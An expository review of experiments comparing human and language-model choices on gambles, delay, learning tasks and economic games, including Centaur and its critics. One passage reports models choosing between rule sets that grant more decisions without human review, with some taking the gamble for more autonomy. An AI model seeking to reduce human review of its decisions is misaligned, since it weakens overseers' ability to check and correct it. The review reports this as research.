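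Suppose a coin toss pays £10 on heads and costs £6 on tails, and the alternative is to stay out and get nothing. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple. For a person with $\lambda = 2$, the toss is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 6 = -1,$$

and she accepts it 27% of the time. For a model with $\lambda = 1$, the toss is worth $5 - 3 = 2$, and the model accepts it 88% of the time.

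Inferring parameters from choices is less reliable. If every outcome on offer is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies all the values and the softmax multiplies them again by $\beta$, so the choices depend only on the product of the two. In this case, a chooser who weighs losses heavily ($\lambda = 2$, $\beta = 1$) behaves exactly like one who is just more decisive ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2$). For this reason, Ge and colleagues' main analysis drops $\lambda$ and fits separate values of $\beta$ for gains and losses.

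Delay needs another formula. People's choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards often fit hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount $A$ after a delay $D$ is worth

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

and a higher $k$ means more impatience. Take someone whose $k$ is 0.02 per day. To her, £80 in 40 days is worth about £44, so she prefers £50 today. Push both payments back by 60 days and the £50 is worth about £23 and the £80 about £27, so now she would rather wait. Someone who discounted by a constant percentage each day would never switch in this way.

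### Tasks that involve learning

In a two-armed bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing the odds. The standard learning model estimates each machine's value, updates the estimate by a fraction of each reward prediction error, and uses a softmax function to choose between the machines. Fitting the model to a player's choices gives separate estimates of how fast the player learns and how consistently they act on what they have learned.

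Variants of the task isolate other habits. In reversal learning, the better machine becomes the worse one without warning, and the experimenter measures how quickly the player switches. In the horizon task, the player makes four forced choices and then has either one free choice or six. New information is useless to a player with one choice left, so if players try the less familiar machine more often when they have six, they are probably exploring.

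The two-step task separates two ways of learning from reward. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There the player picks one of two aliens, whose chances of having treasure change slowly. Suppose a ship makes the rarer trip and the player finds treasure. A model-free player repeats whatever choice came before a reward, and so takes the same ship again. A model-based player takes the flight odds into account and switches ships, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet.

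The model-based player values each ship by what it is likely to lead to. If the expected treasure is 0.4 on one planet and 0.8 on the other, the ship that usually goes to the poorer planet is worth $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, and the other ship is worth 0.68. People's choices reflect both kinds of learning.

In all these tasks, the experimenter assumes that the player wants the points or the treasure. A model-based player is flexible about how to get them, which is part of what action-based theories of desire require, but the experimenter never makes the treasure worthless to see whether the player stops looking for it.

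### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt to reproduce human choices with a single network. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues describe assembling Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, including bandits, lotteries and the two-step task. They rewrote each participant's session as text. In one lottery question, for example, a participant chooses 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4.

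The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these texts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, 0.15% as many. Training counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict which key a person would press next and not to write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

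To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They measured the negative log-likelihood of each choice, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a random guess between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to people's actual choices was therefore 64% for Centaur and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

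Centaur also did well on changed experiments. Psych-101 contains the two-step task with spaceships but not a version with magic carpets. On the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.61 for the cognitive model and 0.63 for Llama. The cognitive model had kept its parameters from the spaceship version. When Da Pelo and colleagues refitted it to some of the carpet players and tested it on others, it improved only to 0.59, so Centaur's lead doesn't depend much on the old parameters. On a bandit with three machines, which was also missing from the training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98.

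In all these tests, Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's real choices so far. A harder test is to let it play by itself, with its own earlier choices in the transcript. When Binz and colleagues did this with the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree as they did. In the two-step task, some simulated players were model-free, some model-based and some a mixture, as is also true of people.

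### What the critics found

Several groups have argued that Centaur predicts choices without doing the tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of its advantage over cognitive models to sequential patterns in people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last response. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no psychological task. When they removed the history of choices from other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

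Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. With the instructions deleted, Centaur still predicted human choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. With only the sequence of key presses left, it did so on two. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. A participant following that order would have pressed J throughout, but Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the cognitive models did.

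This last result seems less damaging than it sounds, because Centaur was trained to predict what people do in such transcripts, and the people in these transcripts were plainly not pressing J every time. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it does make some use of them. The result with bare key presses is harder to explain away. A system that can predict choices better than a cognitive model, without being given any information about what the choices were about, has learned something about how people press keys, which may have nothing to do with what they want.

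Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked whether Centaur could stand in for a participant. They point out that a model can predict choices well without behaving realistically. For example, if a player chooses one machine for 55 trials and then the other for 45, a rule that repeats the player's previous choice correctly predicts every choice after the first except the switch, but a simulated player that followed this rule would never switch.

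In their reversal task, the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when playing by itself it adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched machines. The lack of human data limits the comparison, though people do switch within several trials. In the horizon task, for which the researchers had human data, Centaur predicted choices about as well as the cognitive model but did not reproduce the difference in behavior between having one free choice and having six. This conflicts with the result of Binz and colleagues, who had compared total points and a fitted measure of exploration but not how choices changed over trials.

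Namazova and colleagues also note that the standard comparison puts cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately and test it on more of that person's choices, whereas here it had to predict the choices of people it had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people's choices, but it could infer each person's habits from their earlier choices in the transcript.

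Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's score on the two-step task without any fine-tuning. They gave five ordinary language models material about the task's reward scheme and got scores from 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, although four of the five were significantly worse on an approximate test. They had to estimate each model's probabilities from 150 repeated answers, so the scores are not strictly comparable. When they removed the current trial's reward from the material, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to chance. A human player learns the reward only after choosing, so the original scores may depend heavily on information that no player had when choosing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning was unnecessary, though their warning about the ascription fallacy doesn't depend on it.

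Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply to these critics, but they anticipate some of the objections in their paper. They describe letting Centaur play by itself as a much stronger test than prediction. They also report that it fails where a model of people should fail. In a game that involved guessing what others would do, it correctly predicted human players 64% of the time but artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time, and people had shown a similar pattern. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published version softened this claim. The Nature paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

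Even a perfect Centaur would only be a very good version of the juice imitator, so none of this bears much on motivation.

### Risk and loss in models without human fine-tuning

Language models not trained on human experiments are more interesting here, because resembling people is not the direct aim of their training. Experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4 led to conflicting claims about whether such models share human biases. Newer models are mostly less human in their choices between gambles, because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly.

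Ge and colleagues found that language models fell into two clusters. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost as an ideal maximiser of expected payoff would (correlations of 0.86 to 1), and barely reacted to the order of the options or to a change from gains to losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 reacted strongly to both. People's reactions to these changes were closer to those of the reasoning models. But people's choices correlated only weakly with the maximiser's (0.14), and no leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, so other gambles would probably show smaller differences. Comparing open models in pairs, they found that training in mathematical reasoning was the factor that moved a model from the conversational cluster to the reasoning cluster.

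Marks and Vollberg obtained their loss-aversion figures with gambles of 20p to £12. They also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When rating one outcome at a time, nearly all the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses about halfway to the bottom. The researchers tested two of the models further, and both lost this bias towards gains when they rated all the outcomes together. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did, although one would expect them to if they reported a state that drove choice.

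The most recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). Its basic question offers a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which rises from 5 tokens to 15 in steps of one. A model's certainty equivalent is the point at which it switches to the sure amount, and is about 9.5 for a model that chooses by expected value. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

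The researchers then reversed the order of the options, reworded the question in 37 ways and added 31 different sentences that should make no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5 shifted by nearly a whole token when the order changed and by about 1.5 tokens when it saw all the sure amounts together and not one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but on its own measure, where a higher score means a bigger shift, it is the least.)

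Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are stable because they are calculating, and a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models came closer to expected value when they could reason in writing or see all the options at once, which fits this explanation. Most leading models also switch from never taking the sure amount to always taking it within a single step as it rises, while people shift towards it gradually, which fits too.

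The calculation is not the whole story, however. With dollars in place of tokens, all four of the leading models tested became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At the top, Opus 5 would give up about 15% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. Some models also cared who would get the tokens:

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a person | For another AI |
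|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

In the part of the study closest to a test of motivation, the prompt stated that more tokens would bring the model extra processors, steer its future responses more strongly towards helpfulness, or bring a person money. Eight of the nine models changed their choices in at least one of these conditions, nearly always towards caution, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. These results do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is indifferent to processors or that the other models want them. A chooser who values each token equally will switch between options at the same point whether a token brings a lot or nothing, so GPT-5.6 Sol's choices are compatible with any degree of wanting. The more cautious models may have learned from people's writing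 that one should be careful when something is at stake.

Another scenario offered the model a choice between two sets of rules about how many decisions it could make without human review. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, and wrote that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake. When the guarantee was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Fitting the same formula to Opus 5's choices here would make it look strongly risk averse, though by its own account it was not trying to get more autonomy. That account is only suggestive, because models' explanations of their choices can differ from the actual causes.

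It is still unclear whether a model has a risk attitude that carries over from one setting to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of its models keep their relative position, from more to less cautious, across very different tasks, including steering a drone and allocating clinical care. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' risk attitudes differed greatly between scenarios, especially in Opus 5. These findings could both be right, because the models may keep the same order even if each one's caution varies with the scenario.

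### Delay and effort

There is less evidence about delay, and it is less consistent. Any chooser, however patient, should be more willing to wait when the wait is shorter or the extra payment is larger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of roughly $25 to $85 at various delays, and for most of them, including several reasoning models, the fitted choices did not follow this pattern. These results give little reason to describe those models with a discount rate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems need a different kind of discount function from people.

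When a model does discount neatly, it may be reproducing a pattern from its training text. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking amount in one week. It took the earlier payment when that was at least 17 cents and switched to the later one at 16. Under the hyperbolic formula, this puts $k$ between about 0.06 and 0.09 per week, which would be a plausible estimate for a human subject. But a model doesn't have to wait through the four weeks, and when asked why it had switched, it said that people often exhibit hyperbolic discounting.

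There seems to be no matched comparison between people and current models for effort. An experimenter can ask a person to squeeze a handle harder for more money, and the squeezing is unpleasant whatever the person thinks about it. The equivalent for a model is unclear, because a long answer uses more electricity but the developer pays for it.

### What the experiments leave unmatched

Instructions that describe a real situation for a person can be fictional for a model. In the Psych-101 lottery task, the instructions say that winnings will be added to the participant's bonus. The human participants could expect this money, but Centaur receives none.

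Economists normally insist on real payment because people may choose differently when the money is hypothetical, and people's caution grows with the stakes more clearly when the money is real. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. Four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. Describing a payment makes the prompts more alike, but it does not give the model a stake. Researchers could instead ask people about hypothetical money too, which would match the procedures better but would remove much of the human motivation that the comparison was supposed to measure.

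People also come to an experiment with different needs. Someone who has skipped lunch or is behind with the rent may value £10 differently from someone who hasn't missed a meal or a payment. A model starts each new conversation in the same state, apart from differences in the prompt. Thirty runs of one model are therefore not equivalent to thirty participants, even if their answers vary by a similar amount.

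Even if an experimenter dealt with all of this and found a person and a model with identical values of $\alpha$, $\lambda$, $k$ and $\beta$, the two might not share a motive. Someone may refuse a gamble because a larger sum would be of little extra use to her, because she is afraid of losing, or because she has a duty to be careful with a pension fund's money. Mikaelson and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate an attitude to risk from the diminishing usefulness of the good on offer. The reasons in Opus 5's answer for declining a risky fund included the duty to pensioners.

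The formulas also leave out how much the chooser cares. In the softmax, $\beta$ and the values appear only as a product, so multiplying every value by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves each probability unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale of value by convention, and a chooser for whom money matters enormously can produce the same data and the same fit as one for whom it barely matters.

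## Ultimatum, dictator and trust games

In most of the choices described so far, only the chooser could gain or lose. Economic games add a second player, so the chooser can give up money to help or hurt that player. The amount they will give up shows how much the other player's outcome matters to them relative to their own money.

The table gives the rules of the three best-known games. The averages come from meta-analyses of experiments on people. Bin Tareaf (2026) collected them as benchmarks for language models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

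| Game | Rules | Selfish play | Average human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything | Offer as little as possible; accept anything | Offer 40%; refuse 16% of offers |
| Dictator | A dictator divides a sum, and the recipient has no say | Give nothing | Give 28% |
| Trust | A sender passes on part of a sum, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns as much as they like | Send nothing; return nothing | Send 50%; return 37% of the tripled amount |

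Economists predict selfish play by reasoning backwards from the last move. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer the minimum. In the trust game, a selfish receiver returns nothing, so the sender sends nothing. Real senders roughly break even. If they pass on £5, the receiver gets £15 and they can expect about £5.55 back.

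People offer more in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators, presumably because they fear a refusal. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes a 1994 experiment in which Forsythe and colleagues found this gap among 230 students. They also found that dictators gave more when the money was hypothetical. Language models always play for hypothetical money, so it may be fairer to compare them with the students who did the same.

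Public goods games involve larger groups. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players each receive 20 points a round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gives every player 0.4 points, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6. If all four players are selfish, they contribute nothing and keep 20 points each, but they would each have 32 if everyone contributed everything. People typically start by contributing about half and are down to about 15% by the tenth round. If they can pay to take points away from free riders, contributions rise.

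### Envy, guilt and norms

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, their formula for the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

where $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ the other player's. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and $\beta$ how much they mind having more. Economists often call these envy and guilt.

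Suppose a responder is offered 2 out of 10. If she accepts, the proposer gets 8 and she is 6 behind, so her utility is $2 - 6\alpha$. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore refuses if $\alpha$ is above 1/3. She would refuse an offer of 3 only if $\alpha$ were above 3/4, and an offer of 4 only if $\alpha$ were above 2.

Giving in the dictator game depends on $\beta$. Each pound a dictator gives away costs him a pound and narrows the gap by two, so he gives if $2\beta$ is more than 1, and keeps giving until the shares are equal. The formula therefore predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but many give something in between.

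Another theory is that people dislike breaking a social norm. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a simple version, in which someone who falls short of the norm $c^*$ has utility

$$u_i = x_i - \gamma_i (c_i - c^*)^2$$

where $c_i$ is how much they cooperate and $\gamma_i$ how much they care about the norm. If a dictator has £10, the norm is to give £5 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the best choice is to give £3. A gift of £3 may therefore come from someone who has no feelings about inequality at all but is uncomfortable breaking a rule.

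### Why human play is evidence of motives

A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up real money to leave the proposer with nothing. In a single anonymous round, she can't expect to earn it back through a better reputation. Her willingness to take this loss is evidence of motivation, not just belief, but it doesn't show whether she is angry, envious or upholding a norm.

Brain scans give some further support. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders and found that unfair offers raised activity in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain and disgust. Activity was stronger for unfair offers that people then refused.

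People can make the same choice in a trust game for different reasons, and changing the payoffs can separate those reasons. *Twin differences in the Minnesota Trust Game relate to neural mechanisms* (Kazinka, Kwashie and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the first player either takes $10 for each player or lets the second player decide. The second player then chooses between $20 each and an uneven split. In one condition, the uneven split pays the second player $25, so greed is a reason to betray the first player. In the other, it pays $15, so the only reason to betray the first player is spite. People trusted more in the second condition, but those who generally suspected others of wishing them harm trusted less, especially in that condition.

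In an earlier study of people with psychosis, Kazinka and colleagues found that when the partner had a selfish reason to betray the participant, a higher risk of losing money went with lower activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. When only spite could explain a betrayal, higher risk went with more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. These are correlations in a clinical sample, but they suggest that the brain distinguishes between kinds of mistrust that lead to the same refusal.

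### Language models against human averages

In August 2026 Bin Tareaf had 12 language models play these games and compared their results with human benchmarks. All 12 were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the leading models would behave. A model counted as matching people in the ultimatum or dictator game if its average was statistically within five percentage points of theirs. One model matched the human mean in the ultimatum game, and none did in the dictator game.

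The ultimatum result partly reflects how little each model's offers varied. Seven of the 12 models offered between 47% and 51% on average, close to the even split that people offer most often. The human mean is lower because some people offer much less. A model that makes nearly the same offer every time can match the most common human offer or the human mean, but not both.

The models differed more from people when games were repeated. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data contributed about as much as people do, but by the tenth round none did. Seven were contributing more than at the start, three the same and one less. A simple program that contributes when others contribute came much closer to human behaviour, with its contributions falling from 48% to 7%. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate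 or exploit the other, only three of the 12 models reproduced the human decline in cooperation.

When models could punish one another by paying to remove points, final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

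Larger models differ from one another at least as much. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten of them, using instructions from an experiment in Indian villages and stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only five, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Neither fear of refusal nor a dislike of inequality explains this. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that consistently did the same, and its offers were far below the villagers'.

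*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found average ultimatum offers ranging from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. But when Gu repeated the experiment in *Is AI Becoming More Human?* with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all offered between 30% and 47%. So the extreme offers may be specific to particular models.

Small changes in presentation also affect the models' choices. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models, though a person's taste for fairness presumably doesn't depend on which option comes first. Wang and colleagues found that offering multiple-choice answers instead of asking an open question significantly changed the responses of all four of their models in about half the games.

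### Models that reason before answering

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers with and without extended reasoning, 100 times per game. In its public goods game, four players each chose whether to contribute.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|
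| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% and 42% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% and 30% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% and 28% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41% and 32% | 99% and 93% |

Reasoning lowered giving in all four model families, but it did not always make models less like people. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28%, which is the human average for dictators. However, Polachek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing under their instructions, so neither figure is a good estimate of how generous the model is.

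Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the decision into steps. Contributions fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. The model generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a list will contribute less. Contributions may therefore have fallen because GPT-4o treats a request for careful analysis as a request for selfish analysis, rather than because reflection overrode a generous impulse.

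Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment. In 98 of 100 trials, GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had treated a third party badly, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished such players slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 and demanded a larger share as a responder in the ultimatum game.

In ten-round public goods games, groups of four o1 models earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them. GPT-4o then contributed less over time, and o1 contributed somewhat more. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's cooperation can respond to the other players' behaviour.

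### One round of trust or several

Even selfish players have a reason to send and return money if both know they will meet again. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in chatbots from late 2023 and early 2024. In a single round, the chatbots sent about as much as the 82 women in the human comparison group. GPT-4 and Claude exchanged more when the game had six rounds, but Google's Bard did not. The chatbots' reactions to the other player's previous move seemed random.

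Each chatbot played against itself, with up to 30 games in a single request, so it wrote both sides of the exchange. This is a weak test of trust, because the chatbot deciding whether to trust also decides whether that trust is repaid.

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) avoided this problem by using a program as the receiver. The program returned a fixed percentage of the tripled money in each of ten rounds. If it returned half, a sender who risked $10 got $15 back, so a sender could earn at most $150 over the ten rounds, compared with $100 for sending nothing.

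When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini both earned 67% of the maximum, the same as a player who sends nothing. DeepSeek-R1 earned 90%, because it tried small amounts and sent more when the money came back. In one transcript, o1-mini reasoned that it was playing a one-shot game, although the prompt included the number of rounds left. When told to be helpful instead, o3-mini earned 98% of the maximum.

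A sender who can predict a program's returns doesn't need to trust it in the ordinary sense, only to learn which choices earn the most. The experiment is a reasonable test of planning, but it provides little evidence about whether the models care how the other player fares. The change in o3-mini's behaviour after a new instruction suggests that its earlier caution came from how it interpreted "profit-maximising" rather than from a stable distrust of others.

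### Preference, recall or agreeable training

A generous answer from a language model could come from a learned social preference, an internal state that weighs the other player's outcome and guides choices across situations. The model could also be recalling a famous experiment, since its training text includes thousands of papers on these games. Or post-training may have taught it to be agreeable regardless of the situation. These three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the game.

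| Change to the game | Learned social preference | Recall | Agreeable post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Choices follow what each player would get | Choices stay near the published results | The model gives generously even when this helps little |
| A disguise, with the same payoffs | Choices stay the same | Choices change if the model no longer recognises the game | Choices change with how social the story sounds |
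| Reversed roles | Generosity and demands fit one set of values | Each role resembles its published average | The model gives a lot and demands little |

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points out of 100, which meant that refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. The models faced a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50, so the test did not depend on what another model proposed. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, refused every offer up to 37 and accepted every offer of 40 or more. Another accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed 40.

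Qwen3-32B had no clear cut-off in the ordinary game. In the changed game it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although this lost it points. Bin Tareaf attributes this to memory, because researchers often put the human cut-off at about a third. This is possible, but Polachek and colleagues put the offers that people often refuse at about 20%, so it isn't obvious which number the model would have memorised.

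Selfishness predicts a cut-off at exactly 40, so that cut-off does not indicate a social preference either. Suppose a responder has an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and no guilt, and refusal gives her 40 and the proposer nothing. Accepting an offer of $s$ is worth $s - 0.5(100 - 2s) = 2s - 50$ to her, so she would refuse anything below 45. The one model that passed Bin Tareaf's test showed that it could work out its own payoff, which people with social preferences can also do.

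The prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer sign of recall. People often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, but Qwen3-32B, after cooperating in all of the first nine rounds, still defected in 32% of final rounds. Recall can't fully explain these models' behaviour, though. A model's ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict how it played, and no published average would lead a model to offer 60% or 90%.

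A model can also seem to remember a result because of how the prompt is laid out. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 copies of a model had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. With several models, the copies immediately agreed on the first name on the list, as if they remembered the result. After he shuffled the list separately for each copy, they still settled on one name but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

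The best evidence for a general social state comes from a model's internal activations. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46% as a dictator. They told it to be either generous or selfish, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to find which features differed between the two conditions. They then combined features into a steering direction and applied it without any instruction about character.

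The direction came from the dictator game but also changed the model's behaviour in other games. Steering towards generosity raised the share the model sent in the trust game from 16% to 43%, and steering the other way lowered it to 3%. Contributions to a public good and ultimatum offers moved in the same way. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles, so it was not simply pushing numbers up or down. A model that had memorised a separate answer for each game would probably not behave like this.

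It is less clear whether the direction represents altruism. Steering the model towards generosity also made it demand more as a responder, whereas an altruistic responder would accept less and leave more for the proposer. A preference for equal shares fits this result better, and some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal". Since the researchers found the features by assigning the model a character, the direction may also control which character the model plays.

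The model's unsteered choices don't fit a single social preference well either. It gave away 46% in the dictator game, where the other player can't return anything, but sent only 16% in the trust game, where the other player receives more than the sender gives up and may return some of it. People give less in the dictator game (28%) than they send in the trust game (50%).

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, looked for consistency in choices alone. They fitted weights for a model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and allowed for mistakes such as planning only one step ahead. A fit to one social dilemma helped predict choices in two others, which standard tests of preference did not do consistently. This suggests some shared structure across games, but the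 prompts assigned 24 different sets of priorities, so the consistency may come from following instructions.

Reversing the roles gives some support to the third explanation, agreeable training. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly half as dictators but would accept offers as low as about 10% as responders. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this means a $\beta$ of at least 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of about 0.125. People, by contrast, usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

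*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal in Google's Gemma, with an $\alpha$ of 0.45 and a $\beta$ of 0.54. The $\alpha$ estimate is doubtful, because a responder with that much envy would refuse an offer of 2 out of 10, and Gemma reportedly accepted any positive offer. If so, its true $\alpha$ would be close to zero and the reversal would be larger.

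GPT-4o punished players who had wronged it in only 13 of 100 trials, but punished those who had wronged someone else in 98. We might also expect this from a model trained to serve others and claim little for itself. But Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both situations, so not all models show this pattern.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that post-training led to the most generous offers, but they did not test this. In their revised abstract, they attribute these offers to the risk of refusal, which the models often mentioned in explaining their choices. This is hard to accept as a sensible calculation, because Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself but would accept 10% on average as a responder. A proposer that expected others to respond as it did could have offered far less.

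The obvious test is to have a model play the same games before and after post-training. According to *Coopshift* (2026), earlier work on predicting people's choices includes one-shot and first-round settings that favour aligned (post-trained) models. That would fit Bin Tareaf's finding that models resemble people mostly at the start of a game, but it would not show what the training changed, because a model could become better at predicting a considerate person without becoming more considerate.

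### Whose money is it?

The formulas assume that $x_i$ is the player's own payoff. A model playing for itself loses nothing by making a generous offer, but when it advises a user, the same offer could reduce the user's payoff. The two situations therefore test different things, even if the prompts use the same numbers.

Araujo and Uhlig compared prompts telling the model it had $10 to divide with prompts from a user who had $10 and wanted advice. Llama 3.3 70B's offer to another AI fell from about 92% of the money to 20% when it was advising a user. DeepSeek's model, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less on a user's behalf, while the other two models' offers hardly changed.

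The generosity may still have been real. A person may give away her own money and still bargain hard for a client, because the client's money is not hers to give. But an agreeable model would also switch to hard bargaining, since the user is now the person to please. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary what the user wants separately from who bears the cost.

People have views about how a model should behave when it acts for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and the other half read that a person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own opinion.

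Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate division whether a person or a model had chosen it. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model had chosen them on a user's behalf. The difference was larger for divisions that favoured the user than for those that favoured the recipient.

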